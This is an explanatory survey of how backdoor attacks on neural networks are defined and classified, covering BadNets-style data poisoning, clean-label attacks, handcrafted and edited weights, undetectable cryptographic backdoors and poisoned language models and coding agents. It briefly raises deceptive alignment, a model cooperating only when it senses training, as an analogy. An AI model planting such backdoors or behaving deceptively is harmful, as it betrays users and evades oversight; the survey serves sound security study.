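# How backdoor attacks on neural networks are classified: attacker capability, attack stage and related taxonomies

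## What is a neural network backdoor, and how did surveys come to classify them?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only on inputs with a property the attacker has chosen. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. The name comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is malicious code that lets in anyone who enters, say, a password known only to the attacker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, drew the parallel for face recognition systems that control access to a building. A particular pair of reading glasses can serve as the password, so that the system takes anyone wearing them for an employee with high privileges. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

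Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, and have since planted them through training images, web text and compilers, and in the finished network itself. Surveys have not settled on one way to classify these attacks. Some sort them by what the attacker can access, others by when the change happens or what triggers the backdoor, so the same attack can fall into quite different categories.

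### From training data to a working model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An image, for example, enters as a list of pixel values. Successive layers combine these values according to the weights, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible answer, or label. The designer chooses the architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers and how they connect, and training then sets the weights.

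To train a network, a developer collects examples with their correct labels. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with these labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. The developer holds back some labelled examples to test the network afterwards. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a seven, and it is hard to work out from the weights what rules the network has learned, including unwanted ones.

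Few developers do all of this alone. Training can take weeks on many processors, so they may rent a cloud service to do it, or download a network that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a new task. Developers of large language models similarly pretrain them on huge amounts of text, then fine-tune them and make other adjustments. A compiler may then translate the model into instructions for particular hardware. Finally, developers deploy the model, and it begins processing new inputs.

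The machine-learning pipeline is the whole process from collecting data to using the model day to day. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Backdoor Learning*, one of the main surveys of the subject, that more steps in training give an attacker more chances. Using third-party datasets, cloud platforms or ready-made models saves money, but each gives an outside party control of some step.

### BadNets: a mark in the corner

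The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They worked with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and with an ordinary network that read those digits with 99.5% accuracy. The attack took four steps:

1. They picked a share of the training images at random.
2. They made a copy of each and stamped a mark in its bottom right corner, either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels.
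3. They gave every stamped copy a false label.
4. They added the copies to the original training set and trained the network on the mixture.

The mark is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The triggered behaviour is what the network does when the trigger is present. In one series of experiments, Gu and colleagues tried to make the network read a stamped image of one digit as another specific digit, and they tested all 90 such pairs. In another, they tried to make it read every stamped digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4.

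Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by its clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right, and its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In the next-digit version, the backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% misread by the honestly trained one, and ASR was above 99%. For the 90 single-pair attacks, *BadNets*, the 2019 journal version by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports clean error rates between 0.45% and 0.67% and an ASR of 99.91% in the worst case.

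A customer who tests such a network on held-out digits sees nothing wrong, because none of the test digits carries the mark. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so these images won't trigger the backdoor by accident. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that a backdoor stays dormant without its trigger, so test accuracy alone cannot reveal it.

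Gu and colleagues tested whether training could build a detector for the mark into a network's weights without changing its architecture. They found that it could, and that the trained network's first layer contained filters (small pattern detectors) devoted to the mark. Adding a second network to detect the mark, and a switch to change the answer when it appears, would be easier, but in their scenario the customer specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts.

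Two details of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. First, the poisoning rate, meaning poisoned examples as a fraction of all training examples, was high. Gu and colleagues reported results for 10%, 33% and 50%, and higher rates improved ASR but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *Poisoning attacks*, a set of university lecture notes, call even 10% very large. Second, in some runs the network did not learn properly until Gu and colleagues changed the training settings, including how far each adjustment moved the weights, which not every attacker could do.

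### Threat models, and one mark in three hands

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) treat a rigorous threat model as a precondition of any proper security analysis, because a defence usually works well only under a specific one. For example, a defender who never sees the training images cannot filter out suspicious ones.

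In the BadNets threat model, a user sends an architecture and training data to a hired trainer, who returns the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on data withheld from the trainer. Within those limits, the trainer may add training examples, change the settings of the training algorithm or set the weights by hand.

A data contributor could also plant the same corner mark by supplying stamped, mislabelled images to another person's training set. A contributor with no further access is in a weaker position than the trainer, who can adjust the settings when training goes badly, and the MNIST results alone do not show that a contributor would succeed. Later in 2017, Chen and colleagues provided better evidence using face recognition. Their attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data, but about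 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 were enough for an ASR above 90%.

An attacker can also publish a backdoored network for others to download, but the backdoor then has to survive whatever fine-tuning the user does. Gu and colleagues tested this by backdooring a network for American traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger, and retraining its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. To strengthen the effect, they altered the American network's weights as well as its training data, multiplying the weights that fed the neurons responding to the trigger. With a factor of 20, the Swedish network's accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

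Severi and Oprea thought that fine-tuning all of a network's layers, not just the last few, would most likely remove a backdoor, but recent work on language models gives reason to doubt that this holds widely. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived when they then used only clean data to train the models as agents that act through a command line. When a file path contained a certain word, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of test cases. That figure counts a case as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so it is a poor guide to the risk in a single run. Ordinary requests never triggered the backdoor in the tests.

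The attacker in that experiment is a data contributor, since anybody can post text on the open web, but the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning, just as a publisher's does. An innocent user can supply the trigger, a word in a file path, which weakens the common assumption that the attacker must control the model's inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. That description is right for a stamped digit, because somebody has to add the stamp to the image.

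The corner mark counts as one attack when classified by trigger and triggered behaviour, whoever plants it, but as three when classified by the attacker's access. When attacks are classified by what the attacker altered, the contributor's version is data poisoning, the adding or altering of training data to change what a model learns, while a trainer or publisher may combine poisoning with direct changes to the weights. Security teams face the same ambiguity outside the laboratory. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on coding agents, traces malicious code execution to both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.

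The name "BadNets" is now used in two ways. Gu and colleagues wrote about a malicious trainer and a malicious publisher. Li and colleagues instead describe BadNets as the release of a poisoned training set to victims who then train their own models, and add that it could happen in every scenario they consider. In this second usage, the name refers to the method of stamping a trigger on training examples and relabelling them, whatever the threat model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also uses the name this way, with "BadNet-style" data poisoning as a comparison method for language models alongside an attack that edits the weights directly. A table of attacks that lists BadNets may be using either meaning.

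### What the surveys chose to sort by

Researchers were classifying attacks on machine learning before backdoors in deep networks appeared. The 2019 version of BadNets still used an older division between exploratory attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model, and causative attacks, which corrupt its training. The BadNets attack and most other backdoors are causative, so this division does little to distinguish between them.

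By 2020 there were enough attacks to need a finer classification. The US Army Research Office and the intelligence research agency IARPA had launched TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors, in 2019. Gao and colleagues organised their 2020 review by attack surface, meaning the attacker's capability and the stage of the pipeline it affects. Li and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in 2020 and was revised in 2022, objected to papers that classified methods "simply by the adversary capabilities". They sorted methods by the attacks' own properties, such as whether a person can see the trigger, to help designers of defences recognise the limits of each method.

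In 2021, Guo and colleagues again focused on the attacker, classifying backdoor attacks mainly by the attacker's control over the training process. They also considered what the defender can check, and covered only image and video classification.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) inserted a backdoor during compilation, after any inspection of the data or training would have finished. To show what earlier work had missed, they created a new classification scheme, a map of the pipeline on which they placed earlier attacks. Letters mark insertion points, where an attacker can make a change, and numbers mark inspection points, where a defender can look for it. They put a live version online for other researchers to extend.

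NIST's March 2025 taxonomy is broader. It covers all kinds of attacks on machine learning, and backdoors take up only a few of its entries. NIST counted more than 11,354 preprints in this field between 2021 and July 2024. The taxonomy classifies attacks along five axes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Later classifications covered attacks on language models and agents. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (June 2025) covers poisoning attacks and includes backdoors among them. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) sorts attacks on agents by the part of the agent's workflow they compromise. *AGENTQ* (September 2026), which presents a new attack on agents, similarly reviews work since 2024 by where the trigger or poison enters the agent's operation.

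*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fine-tuning, appeared between those two, in May 2026. It classifies attacks mainly by whether they come before, during or after fine-tuning. It also compares this scheme with those of two earlier test suites for language-model backdoors. BackdoorLLM sorts attacks by mechanism, and ELBA-Bench sorts them by whether they involve fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues regard these schemes as compatible with their own, since each describes a different dimension of the same attacks.

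## What do formal definitions count as a backdoor?

The schemes in the previous section sort attacks that researchers already call backdoors. Formal definitions are meant to specify which attacks count as backdoors, and they differ on some fairly ordinary cases. Survey authors wrote theirs to compare attacks on image classifiers. Theorists needed definitions precise enough to prove when a backdoor can exist and when nobody could find it.

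### Three risks and one objective

Li and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier with three probabilities, which they call risks. C(x) is the label the classifier gives to an input x, y is the correct label, and x′ is x with the trigger added. A function S turns the correct label into the label the attacker wants. If the attacker wants every stamped digit read as a 0, S(y) is always 0. In the next-digit version of BadNets, S(y) is y + 1.

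- The standard risk, R_s, is the probability that C(x) ≠ y, meaning that a clean input gets a wrong label.
- The backdoor risk, R_b, is the probability that C(x′) ≠ S(y), meaning that a triggered input does not get the attacker's label.
- The perceivable risk, R_p, is the probability that a person or a program recognises x′ as malicious.

R_s is one minus clean accuracy, and R_b is essentially one minus ASR. The attacker wants all three to be small, and so looks for the trigger and the weights that minimise

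R_s(clean part) + λ₁ · R_b(poisoned part) + λ₂ · R_p(poisoned part),

where the two parts together make up the training set. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂, which cannot be negative, set how much the attacker cares about the trigger working and about hiding it.

BadNets is a special case. The mark is fixed in advance and may be visible, so λ₂ is 0, and λ₁ is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose the attacker poisons 1,000 images out of 10,000, which makes λ₁ equal to 1/9. R_s is then the number of errors on clean images divided by 9,000. R_b is the number of errors on poisoned images divided by 1,000, and multiplying by 1/9 turns that into a division by 9,000 as well. The sum is simply the total number of errors on the mixed training set, divided by 9,000. Anyone who trains normally on that set is therefore minimising the attacker's objective without knowing it,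 which is why a data contributor needs no control over training. (Adding stamped copies, as Gu and colleagues did, changes λ₁ slightly but not the argument.)

For attacks with invisible triggers, λ₂ is infinite, and the detector should flag an image whenever the trigger changes it by more than a small amount ε. Li and colleagues print this inequality reversed, apparently by mistake, since their version would penalise small changes instead.

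The objective is useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't specify a value of the sum at which a model starts to count as backdoored.

### Conditions for success

Guo and colleagues come closer to a test. Their poisoning ratio α is the same as the poisoning rate, and they add a class poisoning ratio β, the poisoned fraction of a single class. β can be much larger than α. If an attacker poisons 600 of the 6,000 images in one class, and the whole training set has 60,000 images, α is 1% and β is 10%.

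Their attack has to meet two conditions:

1. On clean test data, the backdoored model is about as accurate as a model trained without the poison.
2. Triggered inputs get the target class t with high probability. The test leaves out images that already belong to class t, since these would count as successes even without a backdoor.

R_s does not compare the backdoored model with an honestly trained one. This comparison matters on difficult tasks, where a backdoored model with 70% accuracy would arouse no suspicion if honest training also reached 70%.

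*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) replaces the vague terms "about as accurate" and "high" with a condition on prediction loss. An attack succeeds if, as the training set grows, the backdoored model's average losses on clean data and on triggered data both stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's loss on clean data. This means the model has to learn the backdoor about as well as it learns the real task. The paper assumes an attacker who can only alter data and who adds the same trigger to every poisoned input. It also extends the theory to generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing a label.

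### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a learning problem with two labels can be backdoored, since not every problem can. Their trigger is a "patch function", which alters an input without changing its true label. For example, a spam email with an odd character added is still spam. The attacker patches examples of one class, gives them the other label, t, and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some rule available to the learner fits the whole poisoned set without error, and if a learner that minimises training errors will very probably choose a rule that labels nearly all patched inputs t.

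Whether a backdoor attack is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the number of separate sets of inputs, outside the ordinary data, that the learner could label in any way while still labeling the ordinary data correctly with probability 1. They proved that an attack exists if this capacity is at least one for sets of patched inputs, and that none exists if it is zero.

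Suppose the classifier attacked with the corner mark in BadNets were much simpler, and just multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results. The dark corner pixel is always zero in clean digits, so an attacker can set its weight to any value without affecting them. More generally, a linear classifier with d inputs has a capacity of at least d − s if the data vary in only s dimensions. When the data fill the whole space, there can be no such unused weight. Manoj and Blum give an example with linear classifiers where the capacity is zero, and no amount of this kind of poison can plant a backdoor.

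The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on how complex the learner's rules are, not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' face recognition attack, which succeeded at a tiny poisoning rate, but the theorem assumes a learner that simply minimises training errors and does not directly cover their network. Manoj and Blum also show that a learner that requires a wide margin between the classes can fail to fit a heavily poisoned set, and that this failure is a warning sign of poisoning. The definition excludes clean-label attacks because it requires every poisoned example to have a false label.

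### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor separately from its undetectability. They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor trains a classifier and returns a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that the classifier gives the opposite label. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell rejected applicants advice on which small details to change, and the details could differ for every applicant.

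The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from one the honest training algorithm would have produced. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n. A test fails if its advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. In the black-box version, the test can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, it gets a full description of the model, including its weights. These terms describe the detector's access, whereas Li and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the training set.

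Neither kind of undetectability comes without assumptions:

- **Black-box.** Goldwasser and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from these, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker attaches a signature check to any classifier, and the check changes the output if one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Nobody will hit on a valid signature by trying inputs. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones either, a property called non-replicability. Someone who opens up the model may still find the check.
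- **White-box.** The main construction is for a network with one hidden layer of random features. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that conceals the key, then trains honestly on honest data. Detecting this would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as certain lattice problems on which cryptographers base codes meant to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies on the hardness of a statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis. In the main construction the attacker adds the key itself to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after can copy it.

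*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combines white-box undetectability with non-replicability. Its method works with any training method, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished networks using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs with the same behaviour so that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, but it is far too slow for practical use today.

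A hidden backdoor gives an attacker no advantage if outsiders can do the same damage without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection to the random-features construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, where an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. Their definition therefore requires the backdoor's strength, the ratio of what the key holder can achieve to what any efficient outsider can, to be above 1. It also requires stricter secrecy, in that the honest and backdoored models must follow almost the same probability distribution, so that even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues achieve this for networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, under some further restrictions.

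The triggered behaviour in this work is unusual because Activate turns an input into a clearly different one that gets almost the same output from the network. The output need not be wrong in any ordinary sense, so the attack success rate (ASR) for a target label would not measure this behaviour.

### A trigger drawn at random

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as it can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

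1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal odds, and has to work out which.

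The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The random draw in step 2 is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger x* before choosing f could start with a function that already had an exception at x* and then remove it. The defender could then only guess, since a function with a backdoor added would look just like a function with one removed.

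With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, up to the 50% that guessing gives. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Defence works when ε, the share of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, because f* must then be rather strange compared with its neighbours. With limited computing power, an efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class. No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions used in that proof.

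They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where an AI system learns on its own to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because nobody picks the trigger at random in deceptive alignment.

### Language models without a target label

Definitions of a backdoor in language models must allow for outputs that nobody can list in advance. Some recent papers still use the older form of definition. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) weighs the loss on clean text against the loss on triggered text that the attacker has paired with a target output.

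*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has an example that neither a fixed target nor S(y) can describe. A small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model's answer agrees with the user's suggestion. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima without the prefix and Quito with it. S depends only on the correct answer, but the wrong answer here comes from the question. ASR becomes the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion.

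One solution is to leave the triggered behaviour unspecified. The objective in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds a loss for clean behaviour to a loss for "the triggered behaviour", which is specified separately for each experiment. Its evaluation also covers backdoors made by editing weights directly. Kalavasis and colleagues go further and describe the triggered behaviour as a second language model. The delivered model behaves like an honest model unless the prompt contains a hidden code that meets some condition, in which case it behaves like the second model. The code might be a pattern of typing mistakes. The Quito example fits this definition if the prefix is the code and the second model always agrees with its user. But the definition barely limits the second model, and does not specify how closely the delivered model must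 match either the honest model or the second one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines the trigger more exactly and allows less flexibility in the output. A "verifier" V sorts all inputs into triggers and non-triggers, and the model should give a fixed response r* only to triggers. The backdoor succeeds only if a small share of triggers fail to activate it and a small share of non-triggers activate it. The second condition excludes a model that answers r* to every input, which would have a perfect attack success rate (ASR).

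Under this definition, an attacker cannot use data poisoning to install a rule V that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the attacker installs V by training on examples labelled as triggered or not, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn V too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

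This does not conflict with Goldwasser and colleagues, whose white-box attacker hides the key in the random numbers used for training, not in the labels. In practice, the defender must first have examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make these hard to get.

### The definitions on hard cases

The definitions differ on five cases. An untargeted backdoor makes the model give any wrong answer, not a specific one. A common trigger is one that often appears in ordinary data. A compiler backdoor, like ImpNet, is in the compiled program and leaves the weights clean. An owner's watermark is a secret response that a developer plants to prove ownership later. The last case is a generative model with no fixed target, as in the Quito example. "If compiled" means the case counts as a backdoor only if "the model" refers to the compiled program.

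| Definition | Untargeted | Common trigger | Compiler backdoor | Owner's watermark | Generative, no fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No, needs S(y) | Poor score, as R_s rises | No | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No, needs class t | No, clean accuracy falls | No | Yes | No |
| Manoj and Blum | Yes, only two labels exist | No | No | Yes, if planted by poisoning | No |
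| Goldwasser and colleagues | Yes, the label only has to flip | Yes, but not undetectable | If compiled | Yes | No |
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes, the output only has to differ | No, if above the share ε | If compiled | Yes, if it works for a random trigger | Only with an extension |
| Kaneko | No, needs r* | Yes | If compiled | Yes | No, needs r* |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If compiled | Yes | Yes |

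Li and colleagues' backdoor risk could easily be fixed to cover untargeted attacks. It would count an attack as failed whenever the triggered input still gets its correct label, and S would no longer be needed.

Common triggers are a more serious problem. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) requires a trigger word to be rare in ordinary conversation. It reports that "the" appears in 93% to 99.5% of the conversations in three chat datasets, so a model that misbehaved at every "the" would fail any normal accuracy test. Such a model could still satisfy Kaneko's conditions perfectly, because they measure errors separately on inputs with and without the trigger and ignore how common each kind of input is. It seems better to call the model broken than backdoored, because its owner would notice the problem at once.

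Whether a compiler backdoor counts as a model backdoor depends on what the definition treats as the model. The weights are clean, so even a perfect white-box test of them would find nothing. Definitions based on poisoned data or altered weights exclude this kind of attack.

All seven definitions cover at least some forms of watermark, because none of the formulas includes a condition about harm or consent. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the same secret that gives a malicious trainer extra power can also prove who trained the model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) also treats such backdoors as both a threat and a protection, although it defines a backdoor in words as something that produces "malicious outputs". Whether a hidden response is an attack depends on who planted it and who agreed to it, which the threat model has to specify.

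Every definition requires a trigger, but the trigger can be a change to an input, a key, a single input or a rule that many inputs satisfy. Requirements about accuracy vary more. Guo and colleagues explicitly require that accuracy be preserved, while Li and colleagues let the attacker trade it against other aims. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work, preserved accuracy follows from undetectability, and their basic definition would allow a backdoor in a useless classifier. Christiano and colleagues require the backdoored function f* to agree with the original function f on almost all inputs, including those f gets wrong, which is stricter than requiring equal accuracy.

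Most formal definitions don't require a backdoor to be secret. Guo and colleagues call their accuracy condition "stealthiness", but a backdoor triggered by a bright yellow sticker could meet it. Li and colleagues' perceivable risk concerns only the trigger, and drops out when λ₂ is 0. In Christiano and colleagues' game, a backdoor counts as one even if the defender always detects it. Only the stronger definitions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues require the backdoored model itself to be indistinguishable from one without a backdoor.

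The definitions from Manoj and Blum, Goldwasser and colleagues, and Christiano and colleagues all require an attacker, who poisons the data, keeps the key or chooses f*. Guo and colleagues also describe an attacker, but anyone can check their two conditions on a finished model without knowing its history. Kalavasis and colleagues require only that a suitable second model and condition exist. A weakness that nobody planted could therefore meet either of the last two definitions.

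## Did the attacker change the data or the model?

Most classifications start by separating attackers who poison the training data from attackers who change the model. Li and colleagues divide all backdoor attacks this way. In a poisoning-based attack, the network learns the backdoor during training, typically from poisoned examples. Li and colleagues recognise two kinds of non-poisoning-based attack, which do not depend directly on such examples. Weights-oriented attacks change the network's weights, for instance by flipping bits in the computer's memory, while structure-modified attacks change its layers or connections. Both kinds can happen after training, so a model can contain a backdoor even if its training data was clean.

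### Two dividing lines

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite that runs 20 attacks against 32 defences, draws a different distinction. Its data-poisoning attacker can manipulate only the training data, while its training-controllable attacker also controls the training process. Twelve of the 20 attacks fall in the first category, seven in the second, and Marksman in both. The paper's text lists an attack called Poison Ink under data poisoning, but its table marks it as training-controllable.

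Li and colleagues classify attacks by how the attacker planted the backdoor, while Wu and colleagues classify them by what the attacker could control. The two classifications differ whenever an attacker trains a network on poisoned examples and also controls the training. For example, Li and colleagues classify WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, as poisoning-based, while Wu and colleagues classify it as training-controllable.

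Researchers have classified an early method called the Trojaning Attack in three different ways. As Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) describe it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, the attacker reconstructs substitute training data from a trained network, designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, and retrains the network on examples with that trigger. Li and colleagues classify the attack as poisoning, and Wu and colleagues classify it as training-controllable. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) gives it as an example of manipulating a model's weights or architecture directly, in contrast to BadNets.

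BackdoorBench has no obvious place for an attacker who changes a finished model without training it, and none of its 20 attacks works that way. Some recent papers use three categories instead of two, but the categories differ between papers. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) separates data poisoning, control of the training procedure and direct modification of a pretrained model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) separates data, weights and architecture, and has no category for control of training.

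### Altered images with correct labels

A clean-label attack is data poisoning in which every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Tsipras, Turner and Mądry developed one for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as birds and frogs. They first tried stamping a trigger on ordinary bird images and keeping the label "bird". This hardly worked, because the network could recognise the birds without the trigger, so training did little to link the trigger to the label. Even when they stamped a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

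They then made the images harder for the network to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to shift a picture slightly towards another class. The other added small changes calculated to mislead a separate network. A person could still recognise a picture of a bird, for example, but the trigger was now the easiest feature for the network to learn. With the second method, altering 75 images (0.15% of the training set) gave an attack success rate above 50% for half the classes.

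Clean accuracy stayed at its usual 87%, or 92% when training included randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. Cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but a trigger repeated in all four corners worked better than before.

Wrong labels can expose an ordinary poisoning attack. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among the 50,000 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean ones. Among the 300 images whose labels this classifier rated least plausible, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, calls mislabelled examples "dirty-label" and says they are often the easiest kind to filter out. According to Li and colleagues, clean-label attacks are stealthier but usually succeed less often. The gap may have narrowed since, as *Narcissus* (2022) reports a successful clean-label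 attack that poisoned only 0.05% of the training set.

In all these experiments the attacker altered only images. The victim trained the network with ordinary code, and that training put the backdoor into the weights.

### Weights set by hand or by formula

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argue in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that poisoning is only one way to plant a backdoor. They started with a trained image classifier and looked for neurons they could remove with little effect on accuracy. From these, they chose the ones that responded most differently to images with and without the trigger. They adjusted the weights to widen that difference, then connected the neurons to the attacker's chosen label.

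The attack by Hong and colleagues left the architecture and the original training data unchanged. It used 50 to 250 sample images, mainly to see how the neurons responded. Across four datasets, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 96%, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, 50 samples were enough for an ASR of 100%, while conventional poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned training images to do about as well. Defences that clean the data or monitor training can't catch this attack, because it tampers with neither.

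Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, a different group from the survey's authors, edited two language models, GPT-2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They built on research that treats some layers of a language model as a kind of lookup table, in which one pattern of activity, the key, retrieves another, the value. Let W be the weights of such a layer, and K and V its existing keys and values. K_b stands for the keys that the trigger produces, and V_b for the values that lead to the attacker's output. The aim is to find a change Δ to the weights that minimises

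‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖.

The first term preserves the model's existing knowledge, and the second installs the backdoor. In practice, BadEdit approximates the solution by calculating one change for the backdoor and another for clean versions of the same examples.

BadEdit used 15 examples and two minutes of computing to make GPT-2-XL classify every triggered sentence in a sentiment test as negative, and the model's accuracy on clean sentences was unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning on 67,349 examples, half of them poisoned, had an attack success rate of 99.3%, but it lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 31.6%. After BadEdit, the score was 44.3%.

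The attacker in BadEdit prepares the 15 examples much as in BadNets, but calculates a change to the weights from the examples instead of training the model on them. The attack uses poisoned data, although it belongs on the model side of Li and colleagues' split.

Knowing that an attacker set the weights directly doesn't help much in predicting how long the backdoor will last, because the evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for five passes over clean data, which lowered ASR by about 11% for handcrafted backdoors and by up to 16% for poisoned ones. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, got the opposite result when they fine-tuned a classifier for German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while the handcrafted one disappeared after a single pass. This could be because Hong and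 colleagues kept the same task and had set some values specifically to resist fine-tuning, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues moved to a new dataset. For BadEdit, ASR on two classification tasks was still between 85% and 100% after fine-tuning on clean data.

### Extra parts in the network

Tang and colleagues considered users who buy or download a complete model, where extra parts are easier to hide than in BadNets, whose customer specified the architecture. They describe any backdoored network with the formula

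y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)).

Here f is the normal network, g supplies the attacker's answer, and h detects the trigger and switches between them, equaling 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not. A network trained on poisoned data learns g and h implicitly, mixed in with everything else. Tang and colleagues built them as a separate module of 32 neurons, called TrojanNet, whose only input is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. A final layer combines the module's output with that of the original network, whose weights are unchanged.

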